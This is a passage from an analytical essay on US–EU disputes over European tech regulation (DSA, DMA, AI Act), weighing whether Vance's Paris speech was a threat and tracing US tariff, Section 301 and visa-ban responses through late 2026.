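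Enforcement of the DSA has been slow as well. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024, ten months before Vance's speech, and took until December 2026 to reach its preliminary finding on scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), people in the EU had seen these advertisements billions of times, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. Low fines and long investigations could reflect caution towards Washington, but the Commission was known for slow cases long before Trump returned to office.

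### The Commission's position in late 2026

In September 2026 Virkkunen told Axios that "the differences are not so big" between Europe and the United States in practice, because Europe regulates in advance while American protections often come through court cases (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She also pointed to hundreds of rules in American states. She was attending a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had launched the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

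The Commission had given no sign that it was about to stop regulating in advance. On 31 August it had placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties and given it four months to comply. The next day it sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright.

Virkkunen's best evidence was Meta's August settlement with dozens of American states over children's safety. Meta agreed to strict age checks and daily time limits for teenagers, and to pay about $12 billion, or $17 billion if its competitors adopt similar measures. Echikson (2026), in *US Courts Emerge as Tech’s Sheriff*, considers the settlement more onerous than any European fine. More than 50 MEPs responded by demanding the same protection for European children.

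Echikson thinks such cases have encouraged European officials to ignore American threats of trade retaliation. But American courts can also hold Europe back. The Commission was considering whether to break up Google's advertising business until an American judge declined to order a breakup in September. The business is global, and splitting off only its European part would be difficult.

Virkkunen's comparison works well for child safety and competition, but it does not address Vance's complaint about how the DSA treats lawful opinions. The First Amendment would make it very hard for an American court to require platforms to reduce the risks of lawful political speech. The comparison also does not address Vance's point about small firms, which have to pay for compliance before anyone has accused them of harm.

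## Whether it was a threat, and what the US did next

A threat combines a demand with a consequence. Vance's words "cannot and will not accept" implied a demand, but he named no consequence, so his sentence was not literally a threat. People often leave the consequence of a threat unstated, though, because they expect the listener to infer it. The dispute is about whether Vance's audience had good reason to infer one.

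### The case for a threat

When a government says it "will not accept" another country's policy, it normally intends to act. The United States also had the power to do so, as the EU's largest trading partner and main military ally.

Trump had just shown he was willing to use trade as a weapon. On 10 February, the day before the speech, he ordered 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium from all countries, starting on 12 March. Von der Leyen replied the next day that unjustified tariffs would "trigger firm and proportionate countermeasures". The tariffs had nothing to do with technology law, but Europeans at the summit could easily guess what might happen if they ignored Vance's warning.

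Vance had also once named a consequence himself. In September 2024, he told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that American power came with "certain strings attached", and suggested that US support for NATO should depend on whether Europeans respected free speech. He cited Breton's letter to Musk, wrongly recalling that it threatened Musk with arrest. The remark had both parts of a threat, and it concerned how Europe treated X, a platform covered by the DSA. But Vance was a candidate at the time, so he was not announcing government policy, and he did not mention NATO in Paris.

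Coda Story supplied the missing consequence with its "Or else", and the technology critic Paris Marx also took Vance to be threatening Europe.

### The case against

Just before the refusal, Vance invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them, and just after it he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that heavy rules protect incumbents. On that argument, the harm would come from the rules themselves rather than from Washington, so the sentence was a warning and not a threat. The R Street Institute, which wanted Europe to change course, thought Vance was still open to cooperation.

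Vance named a consequence for authoritarian regimes that misuse AI but none for allies. He may have wanted to keep a friendly tone, or the administration may not have had a policy ready.

But leaving out the consequence also suits someone making a threat, because Europe may back down anyway, and if it doesn't, he has no specific promise to carry out. The invitation is also hard to reconcile with the refusal, because a country free to choose its own model should be free to choose a strict one. The sentence was probably an implied threat that specified no consequence, in a speech that otherwise mostly tried to persuade.

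### The first six months

What the US government did later is an imperfect test of these readings, because it shows what the policy became rather than what Vance meant. Trump, not Vance, decides on tariffs, and new European fines later gave him reasons that did not exist in February 2025. Evidence from the first few weeks after the speech is therefore more useful than evidence from 2026.

The most important early evidence is a memorandum Trump signed on 21 February 2025, ten days after the speech, called *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. It made tariffs the official response to foreign fines, taxes and other burdens that are discriminatory or disproportionate towards American companies. Trump told the US Trade Representative (USTR), whose office runs trade negotiations and investigations, to consider reopening cases against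 digital services taxes in Austria, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Turkey. These taxes take a share of large technology companies' revenue in a country. He also ordered officials to examine whether EU or British rules pushed American companies to restrict speech, and the White House's summary named the DSA and the DMA.

Officials were probably already discussing some of what went into the memorandum when Vance spoke, since a government rarely produces such an order from scratch in ten days. If so, he knew of a possible consequence and chose not to mention it. The memorandum did not itself impose any tariffs. In March, Ribera and Virkkunen assured Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, that the DMA did not target American companies.

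The US acted first against countries outside the EU. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In July he announced a 50% tariff on Brazil. His main complaint was the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, but he also objected to Brazilian court orders against American social media companies.

The administration then opened a case against Brazil under Section 301 of US trade law, which lets the government investigate and penalise foreign practices it finds unfair to American business. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation, Hearing, and Request for Public Comments* (2025) began the case on 15 July, and the case includes Brazil's digital trade rules. These measures fit well with Vance's wording in Paris, where he said "foreign governments" rather than "Europe".

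The administration settled for a promise from the EU. In a joint statement on 21 August, the two sides agreed on a 15% ceiling for American tariffs on most European goods and promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The statement did not mention the DSA, the DMA or the GDPR, and the Commission maintained that it had not agreed to change them.

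Four days later Trump made a threat that Vance had not made, writing that countries with digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" or "Digital Markets Regulations" would face substantial extra tariffs and restrictions on buying American chips unless they removed those measures. The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory. On 5 September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, Trump threatened a Section 301 case to "nullify" such penalties. He did not carry out either threat against the EU that year.

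### Steel, services and visas

In November 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in Brussels that the United States could ease its steel and aluminium tariffs, which Trump had raised to 50% in June, if the EU changed its digital rules. Ribera called this "blackmail". Lutnick was offering to ease an existing penalty, not threatening a new one, but he tied the metal tariffs to technology law, which Trump had not done when he announced them in February.

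In December, the day before the Commission fined X, Vance wrote that the EU "should be supporting free speech not attacking American companies over garbage". He assumed that the fine would punish X for refusing to censor, which was not among the Commission's stated reasons. As in Paris, he objected strongly but did not name any consequence.

On 16 December the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused the EU of discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and wrote that American law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services". According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the administration was preparing a Section 301 investigation. USTR listed European companies that operated freely in the United States, including DHL, SAP, Siemens, Spotify and the French AI company Mistral.

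Unlike earlier warnings, this one targeted services and reached beyond Europe. Most of the trade dispute had been about goods, but this warning gave European software and advertising companies a reason to worry about how Brussels treated Google. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that USTR promised "a similar approach" to other countries that adopted an "EU-style strategy". The Commission replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed.

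A week later the administration did impose a penalty. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States:

- Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had written to Musk
- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse

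Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of working to make American platforms censor Americans. The Commission condemned the decision and said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if needed to defend its regulatory autonomy. Ahmed, who lives legally in the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

The ban is the clearest case of the United States punishing Europeans over online speech, the subject of Vance's first complaint in Paris. But only Breton had helped to make or enforce the DSA, and he had left office more than a year earlier. The ban did not affect the Commission's ability to enforce the law.

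### New threats in 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. The administration then needed another legal basis for its trade policy, which made Section 301 much more important. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reported that USTR intended to use Section 301 to deal with many of the same issues.

In March USTR opened Section 301 investigations of 16 economies, including the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity, meaning factories producing more than the market needs. These are separate from the investigation that technology companies wanted. The Korea Times reported that Greer told a House committee in April that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU. The article's next sentence mentions the Section 301 investigations, which could wrongly suggest they were about digital rules.

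Greer was also trying diplomacy. He said in April that American officials were discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The paper is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. ITIF argues that years of transatlantic meetings on trade and technology failed, and that the United States should prepare a Section 301 case against the DMA in case the new talks fail too.

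The best argument for making threats is that a government that objects politely for years and gets nothing may reasonably conclude that the other side will only listen if ignoring it has consequences. Canada's quick retreat supports this. The EU is harder to pressure because it has a much larger economy and can retaliate. By July, the talks had clearly not stopped the Commission from fining Google.

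In mid-June Trump returned to digital taxes, threatening a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its 3% tax on large technology companies. On 25 June EU governments gave final approval to the tariff cuts they had promised in the 2025 deal, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The next day Trump made a wider threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes.

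News outlets disagree about which countries the threatened tariffs would cover. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, wrote that the threat covered any country with a digital services tax on American firms, which would already include France and Italy. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes it as aimed at EU countries planning new taxes, which could avoid the tariff by not introducing them. The headline of China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026) indicates that the Commission did not give way.

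### The investigation Trump announced

On 21 July 2026, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump and urged him to act against European technology rules. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that they suggested trade investigations, and *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) specified a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA. Vance had criticised the DSA and the GDPR, so the request covered only one of the laws he had named. The GDPR had largely dropped out of the American campaign, even though the evidence for his complaint about it was stronger than the evidence for his complaint about the DSA.

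The Commission fined Google €890 million two days later. Greer said the fine "creates uncertainty" for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). He also said that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget, which was more than many member states contributed, as 冯 (2026) reported in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines do go into that budget and reduce what governments have to pay. This explains why Americans suspect the Commission of imposing fines for the money, though it does not show that the Commission does so.

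On 24 July Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation of the EU and said he expected to impose high tariffs soon (AFP, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026). His post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump launches trade investigation into EU after $1 billion fine on Google*, lists earlier penalties, including $15 billion for Apple "for no reason at all". Most of that sum was unpaid tax rather than a fine. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. Trump also wrote that the Google fine came "without explanation", although the Commission had published its reasons the day before.

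ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement and said it "puts Brussels on notice". Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant, told Yicai that one drawback of tariffs is that they would mostly hurt European exporters with no connection to technology. A machine maker, for example, could lose American customers because of a dispute over search results. Retaliation often hurts unrelated exporters by design, since they may then press their own governments to give way.

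It is less clear that the investigation ever began. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported that the administration was "launching" it, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States "will open" one. USTR, not a presidential post, opens a Section 301 case. It must then request consultations with the government concerned, as it did for the manufacturing cases in USTR (2026). USTR does not appear to have taken this step over the EU's digital laws by early December 2026, more than four months after Trump promised immediate action.

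### After the midterm elections

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 did not change Trump's ability to impose Section 301 tariffs, because these need no new vote in Congress. On 25 November USTR completed the manufacturing cases against 14 economies, including the EU, and found their practices "unreasonable" (USTR, 2026). It proposed tariffs that would take effect only after a public hearing on 25 January 2027.

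Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that tariffs on European goods would be capped at 15%, the level in the 2025 trade deal. The Commission still objected, according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). The administration had an obvious opportunity to charge the EU more over its technology laws, but it kept to the agreed ceiling. Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) puts the separate duties on steel and aluminium at up to 50%, twice the rate Trump announced the day before Vance spoke.

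The threats may still have lost the United States some goodwill, although other disputes probably lost it more. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, says the turning point for European officials was Trump's failed attempt to take over Greenland in early 2026, not any quarrel about technology. In June the Commission proposed a programme to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, a goal that von der Leyen had pursued since 2024. Scott doubts that Europe has the money or the companies to achieve it soon. He also finds that American and European officials privately agree on much of technology policy, including children's safety and Google's app store, but mistrust keeps them from admitting it publicly.
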